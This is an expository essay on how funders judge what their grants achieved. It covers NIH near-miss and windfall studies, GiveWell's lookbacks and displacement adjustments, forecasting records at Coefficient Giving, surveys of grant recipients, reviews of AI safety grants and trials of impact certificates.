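Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the winners, and their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near misses' papers were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. The near misses' papers also received 18.8 percent more citations on average in the first five years and 11 percent more in the next five. The regression discontinuity estimate, 34 percent more citations per paper, also favors the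 near misses but only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The weaker scientists may have given up after narrowly missing a grant. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. If those who left would have written less influential papers, their departure would raise the average influence of the remaining scientists' papers, even if the setback had improved nobody's work.

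To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners until both groups had the same drop-out rate. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most publications overall, which favours the remaining winners. The near misses still did better, and a rough calculation suggests why. Removing 12 percent of the winners' papers, even if none was highly cited, would raise the winners' rate from 13.3 to 15.1 percent, still below the near misses' 16.1. Drop-out could account for a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The test assumes that rejection never keeps someone in the system who would have left after winning, which seems reasonable.

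The winners don't seem to have become complacent, either. Wang and colleagues also compared the near misses with scientists whose applications had scored well above the payline and whose earlier work had been clearly better. Over the following decade, the near misses did about as well as this group. Changes of topic, collaborators or institution did not explain how they caught up, and Wang and colleagues suggest that greater effort or determination may have played a part.

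A funder also needs to count the people who left research. Suppose that 90 of 100 winners and 77 of 100 near misses stay active and publish ten papers each, and that the rest publish nothing. At the rates above, the winners would produce about 120 highly cited papers and the near misses about 124. On these assumptions, the grants make little difference to the number of highly cited papers, but they affect who writes them and who stays in research. Wang and colleagues caution against deliberately putting obstacles in the way of young scientists.

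### Can reviewers predict which grants will succeed?

Near-miss comparisons work only if reviewers cannot reliably tell which applications near the payline are better. Evidence that peer review is imprecise there reflects poorly on the NIH, but it makes these studies more credible.

Sampat considers Li and Agha (2015) the strongest evidence that review scores carry information. They tested whether scores predicted the results of more than 130,000 funded grants after accounting for applicants' past publications and prestige. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), they found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer patents.

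Fang and colleagues reanalysed the 102,740 grants in this dataset that had scored in the 20th percentile or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, percentiles explained only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better percentile than one from the less-cited half about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

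The two analyses are compatible. In the reanalysis, each one-point worsening in percentile was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so a ten-point difference corresponds to about 96 citations, which is substantial when half the grants received fewer than 128. Choosing grants by score can therefore improve the average result of an agency that makes thousands of awards. But citations vary so widely among grants with the same percentile that scores are nearly useless for predicting whether a particular grant will succeed.

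*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* goes further and concludes that scores contain essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. This is too strong, because Fang and colleagues checked whether grants at each percentile did significantly better than those at every worse percentile. Grants could fail that test at every percentile even if performance declined slowly and steadily as scores worsened.

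Correlations between review scores and output among funded grants have other problems. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), who worked at the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, point out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that funded applications cover a narrow range of scores, and that the few funded with worse scores are not typical of applications with such scores. Institutes also negotiate with applicants to fix weaknesses that reviewers identified, so the project they carry out may be better than the one reviewers scored. Nobody can observe what the unfunded projects would have produced.

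Still, the quasi-experiments require reviewers to be imprecise only near the payline. Azoulay and colleagues tested this on 8,704 funded grants ranked within 25 places of the payline and found no significant relationship between a grant's rank and its later papers or patents. This supports comparing applications just above and just below the payline, although this test, too, excludes those that just missed funding.

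Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20 percent of applications and let a lottery choose among them. They propose this mainly to save reviewers' time, but it would also create a true experiment, because chance alone would determine which of those applications were funded. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

### When a field gets more than its share

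An applicant's own publications are only part of what a grant produces, since companies and other scientists may build on the work. Azoulay and colleagues therefore studied whole areas of research. They divided 153,076 NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 into 14,085 areas, each defined by an institute, a study section (review committee) and a year. One area might be the cancer research that the cell signalling committee reviewed in 1995.

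A simple comparison of well-funded and poorly funded research areas can't isolate the effect of NIH grants, because promising science attracts both public and private money. For instance, after the cancer drug Gleevec succeeded, the NIH and drug companies might both have put more money into cell signalling. The companies would then have patented more even if the NIH's spending had achieved nothing.

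The ranking rules provide a source of luck. Because an application's percentile depends on what else its committee reviewed, a cancer application that competes with several excellent diabetes applications can end up lower on the cancer institute's list than an equally good one from another committee. Azoulay and colleagues illustrate this with two areas of cancer research in which every grant costs $2 million. They look at applications within five places of the cancer institute's payline, where each area could expect to win half of its grants:

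| | Cell signalling | Tumour physiology |
|---|---|---|
| Applications near the payline | 5 | 5 |
| Grants expected | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grants received | 2 | 3 |
| Money expected | $5 million | $5 million |
| Money received | $4 million | $6 million |
| Windfall | −$1 million | +$1 million |

The two sets of applications have the same average score and average rank within their committees, but tumour physiology gets $2 million more. The real analysis used 25 places on each side of the payline and adjusted for the applications' scores. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, which suggests that the windfalls were accidental.

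An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.4 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A second method, which uses all changes in funding after adjusting for trends in each disease and each science, gives 3.2 patents with a much smaller margin of error, but it relies less on chance variation in funding. Over half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the institute was responsible for, so an institute that counted only patents for its own disease would miss most of its effect on patenting.

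The study also tested whether NIH funding displaced private research. The 2.7 patents include any that cite research similar to the NIH's, even if they cite no NIH-funded paper. This total would not have risen if public money had merely replaced companies' own spending, but it rose slightly more than the number of patents that cite NIH-funded papers, for which the estimate is 2.3. Companies also did not appear to cut their research in other areas. Some may have cut back while others expanded, but there is no sign that public money reduced private patenting overall. The displacement that Jacob and Lefgren describe is different, because it concerns which funder pays for a particular scientist.

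### How many patents is that?

Even with windfalls, the number of patents depends on a counting rule. A patent may draw on research from many areas, and the figures above divide it among them by fractional counting. Azoulay and colleagues also tried full counting, which would be appropriate if the patent needed every one of those areas. The estimates from their second method change enormously:

| Additional patents per $10 million | Fractional counting | Full counting |
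|---|---|---|
| Patents that cite NIH-funded papers | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Patents that cite NIH-funded or similar papers | 3.2 | 446 |

They prefer fractional counting because patents cite 14 papers on average, and it is hard to believe that all of them were necessary. The proportional effect of funding depends much less on the counting rule than the number of patents does. Under either rule, 10 percent more funding for an area goes with 7 to 8 percent more patents that cite NIH-funded papers, and about 5 percent more when the count includes patents that cite similar papers. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that more funding leads to more patenting than to any particular number of patents.

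The estimate in dollars also depends on how credit is divided among a drug's patents. An extra $10 million in NIH funding leads to about 0.054 additional patents on approved drugs. Each drug has about eight patents, and the average drug earns $3.47 billion over its lifetime. If all eight patents were essential, each could get credit for all of the drug's sales, and the extra funding would generate $187 million in sales. If they contributed equally, the figure would be $23.4 million. Azoulay and colleagues use the lower figure to estimate that $1 of NIH funding leads to roughly $2.34 in drug sales. They decline to calculate a rate of return, because sales are not the same as the benefit to society and much NIH research never leads to a patent.

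These figures estimate counterfactual impact, or how much patenting would fall if an area lost $10 million, rather than the NIH's share of the credit. In 2008 the NIH paid for 28 percent of US medical research, while drug and biotechnology companies paid for 52 percent. A windfall shows what the last few million dollars of public money added, but not how to divide credit for the result between the NIH and the companies.

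### Funding people instead of projects

Quasi-experiments can also compare ways of giving money. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports scientists rather than specific projects and lets them change direction. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared its investigators with NIH grantees, who faced shorter review cycles and had to promise specific results.

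According to *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a blog post about the study by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, the economists compared 73 life scientists whom the institute had chosen in 1993, 1994 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects. They followed the 73 scientists until 2006.

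Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso had no cutoff to use, so they gave more weight to the NIH grantees who most resembled the Hughes investigators, then compared how each group's work changed over time. The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into more novel lines of research. Sampat adds that they had more papers that did worse than the investigators' own earlier work. We would expect more successes and more failures if the institute's terms encouraged scientists to take risks.

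However, the institute tries to choose scientists who are about to do exceptional work. If it does this well, its investigators would have outperformed equally accomplished colleagues even on ordinary NIH grants. Matching scientists on their past records cannot avoid this problem, though a near-miss comparison largely does. The institute also offers detailed feedback and requires less paperwork, so the study cannot isolate the effect of longer funding. And because both groups had substantial support, the study does not estimate what the Hughes money achieved compared with no money.

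More recent work supports the idea that NIH rules discourage risk. Sampat describes a 2025 study by Greenblatt and Azoulay that found riskier research fared worse at NIH grant renewal, especially if the scientist was new. But the study included only funded grants, so it could not show how reviewers treat risky proposals from applicants they reject.

### Seventy years of official reviews

Officials have been asking whether the NIH is worth its budget since long before economists had its scores for grant applications. The agency's annual budget rose from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81.1 million in 1955 and $959 million in 1965, and Sampat counts at least a dozen major reports on its research funding since the Second World War. The 1955 report addressed whether the programme had outgrown the supply of worthwhile projects, and whether the NIH needed to fund fields that philanthropies already supported.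 A 1960 committee considered whether federal money would replace other funding, and concluded from overall spending trends that it had stimulated other funders. A 1965 committee concluded that Americans were getting their money's worth.

These conclusions rested mostly on impressions and descriptive figures. A rising trend in private spending, for example, does not show what companies and philanthropies would have spent if the NIH had stayed small. The windfall study offers much better evidence, but only about patents and only for modest changes in a research area's budget. Sampat considers it unsettled whether companies and philanthropies would replace the money lost in a large cut. Economists have also done little research on large targeted programmes such as the War on Cancer, the cost of paperwork, or the NIH's division into 27 institutes and centres.

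Limited access to data is part of the problem, because much of the best work depends on confidential scores or records of unfunded applications, which the NIH has shared with only a few researchers. Sampat wants the NIH to open more of these records and run randomised trials of its review process. As early as 1976, an internal team recommended an experiment in funding speculative, high-risk proposals, but the director put it off until someone devised a better method. Jerome Green, who ran the agency's grants division from 1986 to 1995, regretted that many scientists who become administrators "lose their fondness for careful experimentation".

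## What do philanthropies learn when they review their own grants?

Private foundations can seldom study their grants the way economists study the NIH's, partly because they make far fewer. GiveWell (2026) counted 131 grants, worth $418 million, in the year to the end of January 2026, whereas Azoulay and colleagues analysed 153,076 NIH grants. Foundations also rarely rank their applicants, and without a ranking they can't compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed funding.

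Some foundations also expect most of their grants to fail. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, named this approach hits-based giving. It reasoned that if a few enormous successes account for most of the good a foundation does, the foundation should accept many failures for a better chance of backing one of those successes. That means sometimes funding projects that have little evidence behind them or that most experts doubt.

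A small review is a poor test of this strategy. Suppose a foundation makes 100 grants of $1 million each. Two produce benefits worth $100 million each and the other 98 produce nothing, so the foundation doubles its money. A reviewer who examines ten grants at random has an 81 percent chance of finding only failures. If the ten include one of the successes, the reviewer will estimate a return of ten to one. A high success rate may be a bad sign, because a foundation can raise it by choosing safe projects that could never become large successes.

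### Guessing what other funders would do

GiveWell mainly funds health programmes rather than research. The results of health programmes are easier to count than those of research, so GiveWell's experience is a good indication of how much a funder can learn in favourable conditions.

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) imagines a charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. Over the years, GiveWell has used three methods to calculate the cost of saving a life in such a case:

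| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Discount the government's costs by half (2014–2016) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved (since 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

The third method measures the charity's counterfactual impact per dollar, which is what a donor choosing between charities needs. Compared with counting everyone's costs equally, it doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity that relies on donated drugs, and cut the Against Malaria Foundation's by a fifth. But it requires a guess about what the other funder would have done, and a partner that already pays most of the cost might have been willing to pay all of it. GiveWell warned in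 2011 that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely somebody else is leveraging the donor.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) shows how much these guesses matter. Malaria Consortium, a charity, gives young children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell estimates that if it did not fund the programme, the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for it is 20 percent in Sokoto, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. It also estimates that money from the Global Fund, one of the two, does about 14 percent as much good in its next-best use. If the same is true of the other funder, a grant that displaces either one's money loses about 86 percent of its value, so the expected loss is about 17 percent in Sokoto and 56 percent in Togo.

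GiveWell estimates that in Sokoto the programme is about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but only 11 times in Togo. If other funders were as unlikely to step in in Togo as in Sokoto, the figure for Togo would be about 21, so displacement explains roughly half the gap. A reader asked why GiveWell had chosen its probabilities of other funders stepping in, rather than, for example, 80 percent. Staff replied that the probabilities were "necessarily subjective guesses". At 80 percent, the figure for Togo would fall to about 7.8, just under the 8 that GiveWell required of its top charities at the time.

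### GiveWell's reviews of past grants

In July 2025 GiveWell published its first two formal reviews of individual grants, which it calls lookbacks. Each compares the benefits that staff expected when they made the grant with a new estimate based on what they have learned since. One covers a grant to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) gives these figures:

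| | Estimate when the grant was made | Estimate in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the grant | $16.8 million | $16.8 million |
| Cost per child enrolled | $38 | $18 |
| Enrolled children who would have been vaccinated anyway | 67% | 76% |
| Deaths averted before age five, before adjustments | 3,676 | 6,452 |
| Adjustment for leverage and displacement | −13% | −14% |
| Deaths averted, after all adjustments | 4,297 | 7,937 |

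GiveWell originally estimated that the grant would enrol about 440,000 children, a third of whom would not otherwise have been vaccinated. It expected 4.4 percent of unvaccinated children to die from vaccine-preventable diseases, and vaccination to prevent 57 percent of those deaths. Multiplying these figures gives roughly the 3,676 in the table. GiveWell then added deaths averted later in life and made several smaller adjustments, including the one for other funders.

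The calculation contains two counterfactuals: whether a child would have been vaccinated without the programme, and whether somebody else would have paid for the programme without GiveWell. The estimate of deaths averted nearly doubled, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as expected, while the adjustment for other funders barely changed. GiveWell therefore learned a great deal about how well New Incentives had done, but much less about whether GiveWell's money was necessary.

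The figure of 7,937 deaths averted also comes from a model, not a count. The model is of the same kind but has newer inputs, some of which are still guesses. GiveWell acknowledges that it has learned little about how far vaccination rates would have risen anyway, and has no comparison data from areas without the programme. If 80 percent of the children would have been vaccinated anyway, instead of 76 percent, the grant would have averted about 6,600 deaths.

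The second review, of a grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria, was less encouraging. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) reports that the $5.5 million Helen Keller Intl spent in the first two years will avert about 450 deaths, rather than the 2,200 GiveWell had expected. The cost per death averted rose from $2,500 to about $12,200. New data suggested that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and that more of them would have received supplements without the campaigns. This review did change a counterfactual estimate, but the estimate was again of what would have happened without the programme, not without the funder.

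GiveWell found errors in its New Incentives review twelve days after publishing it. Among other mistakes, staff had used the costs they originally expected instead of those they later observed. Correcting this raised their estimate of the deaths averted by all $120 million of their grants to New Incentives from about 27,000 to 45,000. An outside critic had prompted them to recheck the figures, although the criticism concerned something else. Staff could easily have missed such a large error if the review had not been public.

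### Better evidence on what would have happened anyway

GiveWell's later reviews rely less on updating old models. In *Looking Back to Give Better*, a June 2026 webinar, staff discussed a grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for bednets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The net campaigns reached provinces at different times, so staff could compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after. They concluded that the campaigns had cut the risk of child death by about 25 percent, close to what they had expected. This is much stronger evidence that the nets saved lives, but another funder might have paid for them without the grant.

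GiveWell came closer to testing whether the funder made the difference when it reviewed grants worth $13 million to Results for Development, which advised the Tanzanian government on supplying amoxicillin, an antibiotic, to treat children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities with the drug in stock rose from about 48 percent to 90 percent, but the government already wanted to increase the supply. GiveWell therefore compared amoxicillin with medicines that the grants did not target, such as paracetamol. Stocks of these generally rose too, but more slowly.

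The comparison is some evidence that the grants helped, but it could overstate or understate their effect. A government that seeks help with one drug probably considers it a priority, so the supply of that drug might have grown faster than that of other medicines even without advice. But Results for Development also helped officials forecast demand for bednets and HIV drugs. If that advice improved the supply of the comparison medicines too, the comparison would understate the effect.

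GiveWell also learned not to rely on a grantee's own monitoring. In 2022 it gave Evidence Action about $65 million for dispensers that let people add chlorine to their drinking water. A separate study in Kenya found much lower use than the charity's surveys had suggested, so GiveWell and Evidence Action commissioned independent checks. According to GiveWell, only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as it had expected, and it did not renew the funding. Staff think most of the discrepancy arose because surveyors had not followed the written procedure, for instance when choosing which households to visit.

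### Forecasts at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's staff often make predictions about a grant before they approve it, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) examined the 2,850 predictions they had made by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had marked 743 as true or false.

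Prieto measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

The foundation's average was 0.217. A forecaster who gave every event either a 68 or a 32 percent chance, and whose events happened that often, would do about as well. Staff were usually right about how uncertain they were but were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected this was because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

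They did worst when they were most confident. Events they considered more than 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. But there were only eight such predictions, and even a forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time would get five or fewer out of eight about 4 percent of the time. In a later discussion, Prieto reported that further checks on the whole set of forecasts also pointed to mild overconfidence.

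GiveWell appears to have done worse with its 21 predictions about New Incentives. It counted eight as accurate, but that count is a crude measure, because a 70 percent forecast should fail three times in ten. The predictions' average Brier score is about 0.30, so GiveWell would have done better by predicting 50 percent every time. The poor score could be partly bad luck, because there were only 21 predictions and several were about the same vaccine shortages.

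Staff at Coefficient Giving usually score their own predictions, and can choose to predict things that are easy to forecast. But even perfect scores would show only that they can predict what their grantees will do. One of Prieto's examples is an 80 percent chance that the foundation will want to renew a grant, which is a forecast of its own opinion. None of his examples concerns what would happen without the grant. Predictions about hiring or opening offices also reveal little about whether a project will become one of the rare large successes that justify hits-based giving. Staff could test their judgement of what would happen without a grant by also forecasting whether the projects they reject will go ahead, then checking.

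### Asking the people who got the money

Fast Grants asked its recipients what would have happened without its funding. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up the programme in April 2020 to fund Covid-19 research within days. It raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. In a 2021 survey that the founders described in the online magazine Future (2021), 64 percent of respondents said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 percent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news story in *Nature*, gives 67 percent instead of 64, based on 80 recipients.

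This survey asks recipients whether the funder made the difference, but they may not know who else would have funded them, and they have a reason to please a donor who might give again. Scientists can also misjudge such things badly, as those in Hill and Stein's survey did when they estimated their chance of losing a race. A recipient's answer also covers only their own laboratory's work, though another team might have made the same discovery.

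The founders wrote that most recipients might well have found money eventually, and their best guess was that the programme had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. Whether a grant made work possible or only sped it up makes a large difference to the grant's value. If a new testing method is useful for only two years, a grant that brings it forward by six months is worth a quarter as much as one without which nobody would have developed it.

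Fast Grants received more than 6,000 applications, so it could have made a better comparison by asking a sample of the thousands of rejected applicants whether they found other money and how long it took. They would not be a perfect control group, since reviewers had judged their projects less promising. But if most of those projects went ahead anyway, it would be hard to believe that two-thirds of the funded projects could not have gone ahead without the grant.

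A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made the same suggestion to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and runs a small grants programme called ACX Grants. Its first two rounds, in late 2021 and early 2024, cost about $3 million in total. In an early review, *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees rated themselves from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning the project was going about as well as expected. In 2025 Alexander published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which combines grantees' reports with his own comments. Many grantees did not reply.

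These reviews mainly show whether grantees did what they had planned, and sometimes even that is unclear. One of Alexander's grants supported a campaign for approval voting in Seattle, in which voters can choose as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival system on the ballot, and voters narrowly adopted that instead. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call this a success. He was also unsure about his science grants, many of which led to papers that showed no sign of having changed anything.

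To check whether the money had been well spent, Alexander imagined that he was an investor. Start-ups that came out of the programme were worth about $50 million, and an early investor's share, typically about 5 percent, would be worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to such projects. If the charitable projects did equally well, they would add another $10 million, bringing the total to $12.5 million, four times the programme's cost. He treats this as a sanity check rather than a serious estimate. Without Manifold, a prediction-market company once valued at $22 million, the total would fall to about $7 million.

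The investor's 5 percent is a credit share set by bargaining, and would be the same even if all these companies would have existed without a grant. Alexander came closer to the counterfactual question with Innovate Animal Ag, an animal welfare organisation that Open Philanthropy had already funded. He called it an overdetermined choice because anyone could see that it was good, yet it did excellent work and still seemed to need more money. He wondered whether this answered the worry that funding obvious winners makes little difference. It does only in part, because an organisation that needs more money may still be able to raise the next dollar from somebody else.

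### Outside reviews of AI safety grants

The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined the outcomes of about two dozen grants from the fund's first two rounds, using public information because contacting grantees would have taken much more work. This is an easy way to check whether people produced anything, but it favours those who publish over those who, for example, advise officials in private. It also measures only grantees' success. If a researcher published three good papers, the public record won't show whether a university would have paid for them without the grant.

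Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine large grants. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, had earlier tried a similar exercise with pieces of research. Relative estimates don't require an absolute unit such as lives saved, which is useful when nobody can yet observe the final outcome. They can also be checked for consistency. Someone who values grant A at ten times B, and B at three times C, should value A at thirty times C.

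The researchers' own estimates were often inconsistent. They estimated the grants' values by two methods, and for each estimate gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. For five researchers and five of the grants, the two ranges did not overlap in 9 of 25 cases, or 36 percent. If the ranges had been as reliable as the researchers believed, this should have happened in at most 20 percent of cases, because each range would miss the true value only a tenth of the time. Two researchers' ranges overlapped for all five grants, while two others' overlapped for only one. The researchers may also have agreed with one another more than they otherwise would have, because Sempere included his own opinions when he briefed them on the grants.

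A rough calculation for a grant to an Oxford group that studied AI governance shows where such uncertainty comes from. Sempere assumed a 12 percent chance that somebody would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, before 2030. He put the chance of this happening in Britain at 30 percent, and the chance that a British system would come from DeepMind at 90 percent. He supposed that the group's work raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50 to 55 percent. He concluded that the group had reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.081 percentage points, but his inputs give 0.162.

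That error matters less than the uncertainty about the last input. Sempere based the five-point improvement mainly on the group's leader, Allan Dafoe, having taken a senior strategy post at DeepMind. He could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from under half a point to more than five, which is at least a tenfold range. The figure also describes the effect of the whole group, so to credit it to the grant, we would need to know whether the group would have found other funding and whether Dafoe would have got the job anyway. Sempere recommends the quick comparisons for finding disagreements and making a first evaluation, but more detailed models for important decisions.

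### Why funders publish so few reviews

The Long-Term Future Fund has said that it should publicly review more of its grants. It commissioned some work of this kind but was unhappy with the results, and said it was looking for a better approach. Outsiders can't tell whether the work was poor or its conclusions were unwelcome. An independent reviewer who could publish without the funder's approval would remove that doubt, but would still need the funder's records.

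Confidentiality also keeps some grants, perhaps including the most important ones, out of public reviews. The fund keeps some of its most notable advocacy grants private, and two ACX grantees, one of them a biosecurity centre, asked Alexander not to publish details.

Reviews also take a lot of staff time, and a foundation has little to gain from publishing one that makes it look bad. GiveWell has made grants for many years but began formal reviews only recently. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, attributes the change largely to a bigger team. AI has also reduced the work involved. For the bednet review, staff used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to help analyse health surveys, and used AI to process more interviews than they could have handled before.

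As of mid-2026, Hassenfeld believed it was still extremely rare for a funder to systematically compare actual results with expected ones and use the findings in later decisions. GiveWell plans to do more of these reviews. No comparable series seems to have been published for AI safety grants. In that field, Sempere's work covers awards made in 2018 and 2019, and Prieto's data end in March 2022.

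## Can credit for research be bought and sold?

A foundation would have a strong reason to study past work if it were deciding how much to pay for it, whereas it gains little by publishing a review of its own grants. In *Certificates of impact* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a market in which funders would pay for past work. Anyone who does something good could issue an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for it. Funders could buy the certificate after the results appeared, for whatever they thought the work was worth.

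### What the buyer gets

For Christiano, a certificate is valid only if the people who did the work issue it and it is the only one for that work, though they can divide it into any number of pieces. A certificate has value because, by convention, everyone who uses the system treats owning it as equivalent to having done the work. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible therefore tries to collect certificates for as much good as possible, either by doing good directly or by paying those who did.

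Selling credit works only if the seller gives it up. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Losing a certificate*, argued that sellers should treat a sale as if it undid the good their project had done. They should therefore accept no less than they would require to let someone undo it. Suppose a researcher has published a dataset and thinks it does as much good as a $3,000 donation to her favourite charity. She should refuse any offer below $3,000. A foundation that would have paid up to $5,000 to have the dataset created should pay up to $5,000 for the credit. At a price of $4,000, both gain. The foundation then counts the dataset among its achievements and the researcher stops counting it among hers, so it isn't counted twice.

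A team divides its certificate among its members and backers the way business partners divide profits. Christiano hoped this would force people to agree openly on who was responsible for what, and leave them less reason to mislead donors. The shares sum to the whole, as Shapley values do, but they depend on bargaining power. In the earlier example of a laboratory that needs a grant from either of two funders, the laboratory could make the funders compete and keep nearly the whole certificate, even though its Shapley value is only two-thirds.

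Double counting can also return when contributors issue separate certificates. Suppose one team's dataset and another team's analysis were both necessary for a result worth $100,000. By Christiano's rule, a buyer should pay as much for a certificate as for causing the work to happen, so each certificate is worth up to $100,000. Two buyers who don't consult each other could therefore pay a total of $200,000 for the same result. To avoid this, the teams would have to agree on a joint certificate, or the buyers would have to agree on how much of the result each team produced, which is the kind of argument Christiano hoped certificates would replace.

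Christiano himself pointed out another weakness, which is that certificates also pay for work that would have been done anyway. In his example, if everyone who cares about cosmology used certificates, the price of a unit of cosmology should settle at the cost of producing one more unit, because anyone who could produce it for less would do so and sell the certificate at a profit. But some high-energy physicists produce cosmology as a by-product of their own research, and they would collect the same price. If 80 of 100 papers would have appeared anyway and each certificate sells for $1,000, cosmology's funders spend $100,000 to gain 20 papers, or $5,000 for each additional one. Christiano guessed that a lot of cheap, valuable work goes undone for lack of any reward, and that getting it done matters more than these windfalls. That is plausible for work that academic careers don't reward, such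 as maintaining software, but much less plausible for a discovery that several laboratories are already racing to make.

### The Impact Purchase

Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tested the idea in 2015, planning to spend $10,000 over the year. The Impact Purchase (2015) reported eight submissions in the first round, ranging from research to party planning. The organisers declined to evaluate three of them. Two of these, teaching a course and getting some papers translated, were rejected partly because it was hard to separate the seller's contribution from other people's. The organisers bought parts of two of the remaining five projects. They paid $600 for half of a review of the evidence on donation matching, and $400 for 3 percent of Oliver Habryka's work coordinating parties around the world to celebrate the end of an online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

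Ben Kuhn, who wrote the review, had set his price as Christiano and Grace recommended, by naming the lowest sum for which he would undo the good his post had done. He thought the buyers were mainly paying to give him an incentive to write other things they would want to buy. On this view, the certificate is a form of bookkeeping that stops him from selling more than 100 percent of a post. He doubted that it would transfer much of the social credit, since readers might still give him nearly all of it. He also noted that the incentive was weak, because there were only two buyers and they might stop at the end of the year.

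The organisers' published reasoning consists largely of judgements about credit shares. They estimated that 1,300 people had attended the parties and that each attendance led to about $15 in donations. They thought that central coordination had doubled the size of the event, and gave Habryka half the credit for the increase, or a quarter of the credit for the whole event. That comes to $4,875, which they rounded to $5,000. A quarter is also Habryka's Shapley value if the local organisers would have drawn half as many people without him and he would have drawn nobody without them. His counterfactual impact would be twice as large, so the valuation depended on a choice of method that certificates were supposed to make unnecessary.

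The organisers had less evidence for valuing a group that ran effective altruism meetings in Melbourne. They thought the movement in the city had produced about $100,000 a year in donations and work, and that the benefits would last at least five years. After a few conversations, they assigned 10 percent of the responsibility to the formal group, based on what they called a vague intuitive feeling. They settled on a value of $70,000. In the third round they bought one-seventieth of the founders' work for $1,700, which implies a price of $119,000 for the whole. In the same round, Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, bought 0.4 percent of it for $200, which implies $50,000. If the market had worked as Christiano's theory predicts, the two prices would have been close.

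The organisers designed the auction so that sellers would do best by naming an honest price, because the price they named affected whether they sold but not how much they received. By December the organisers had spent half the budget and were ready to abandon this design. They had found that it took too much of everyone's time and could not guarantee honest prices once there was more than one buyer. For the final round, they simply asked sellers to describe their work in a sentence and name a price.

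### Adding investors

The Impact Purchase paid people for finished work, so they had to find the money to do the work first. Later trials added investors, who fund a project at the start in return for a share of its certificate. If the project succeeds, they sell that share to a retroactive funder, which pays for results after they appear. Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company, compared this to venture capital in a pitch to potential funders. Scott Alexander considered possible designs in *Impact Markets* (2022). He preferred to divide a certificate into small shares and sell them through an assurance contract, under which nobody pays until buyers have pledged enough to fund the whole project.

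In 2023 Alexander and Manifold tried a small version for forecasting projects. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful ones, and investors funded 18. About six months later, five judges estimated what each project had been worth, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median estimate. The results were:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money that investors put in | $33,220 |
| Value of all the certificates at the investors' prices | about $45,000 |
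| Value at the judges' median estimates | $21,125 |
| Value after Alexander and Manifold raised two of the prices | $31,125 |

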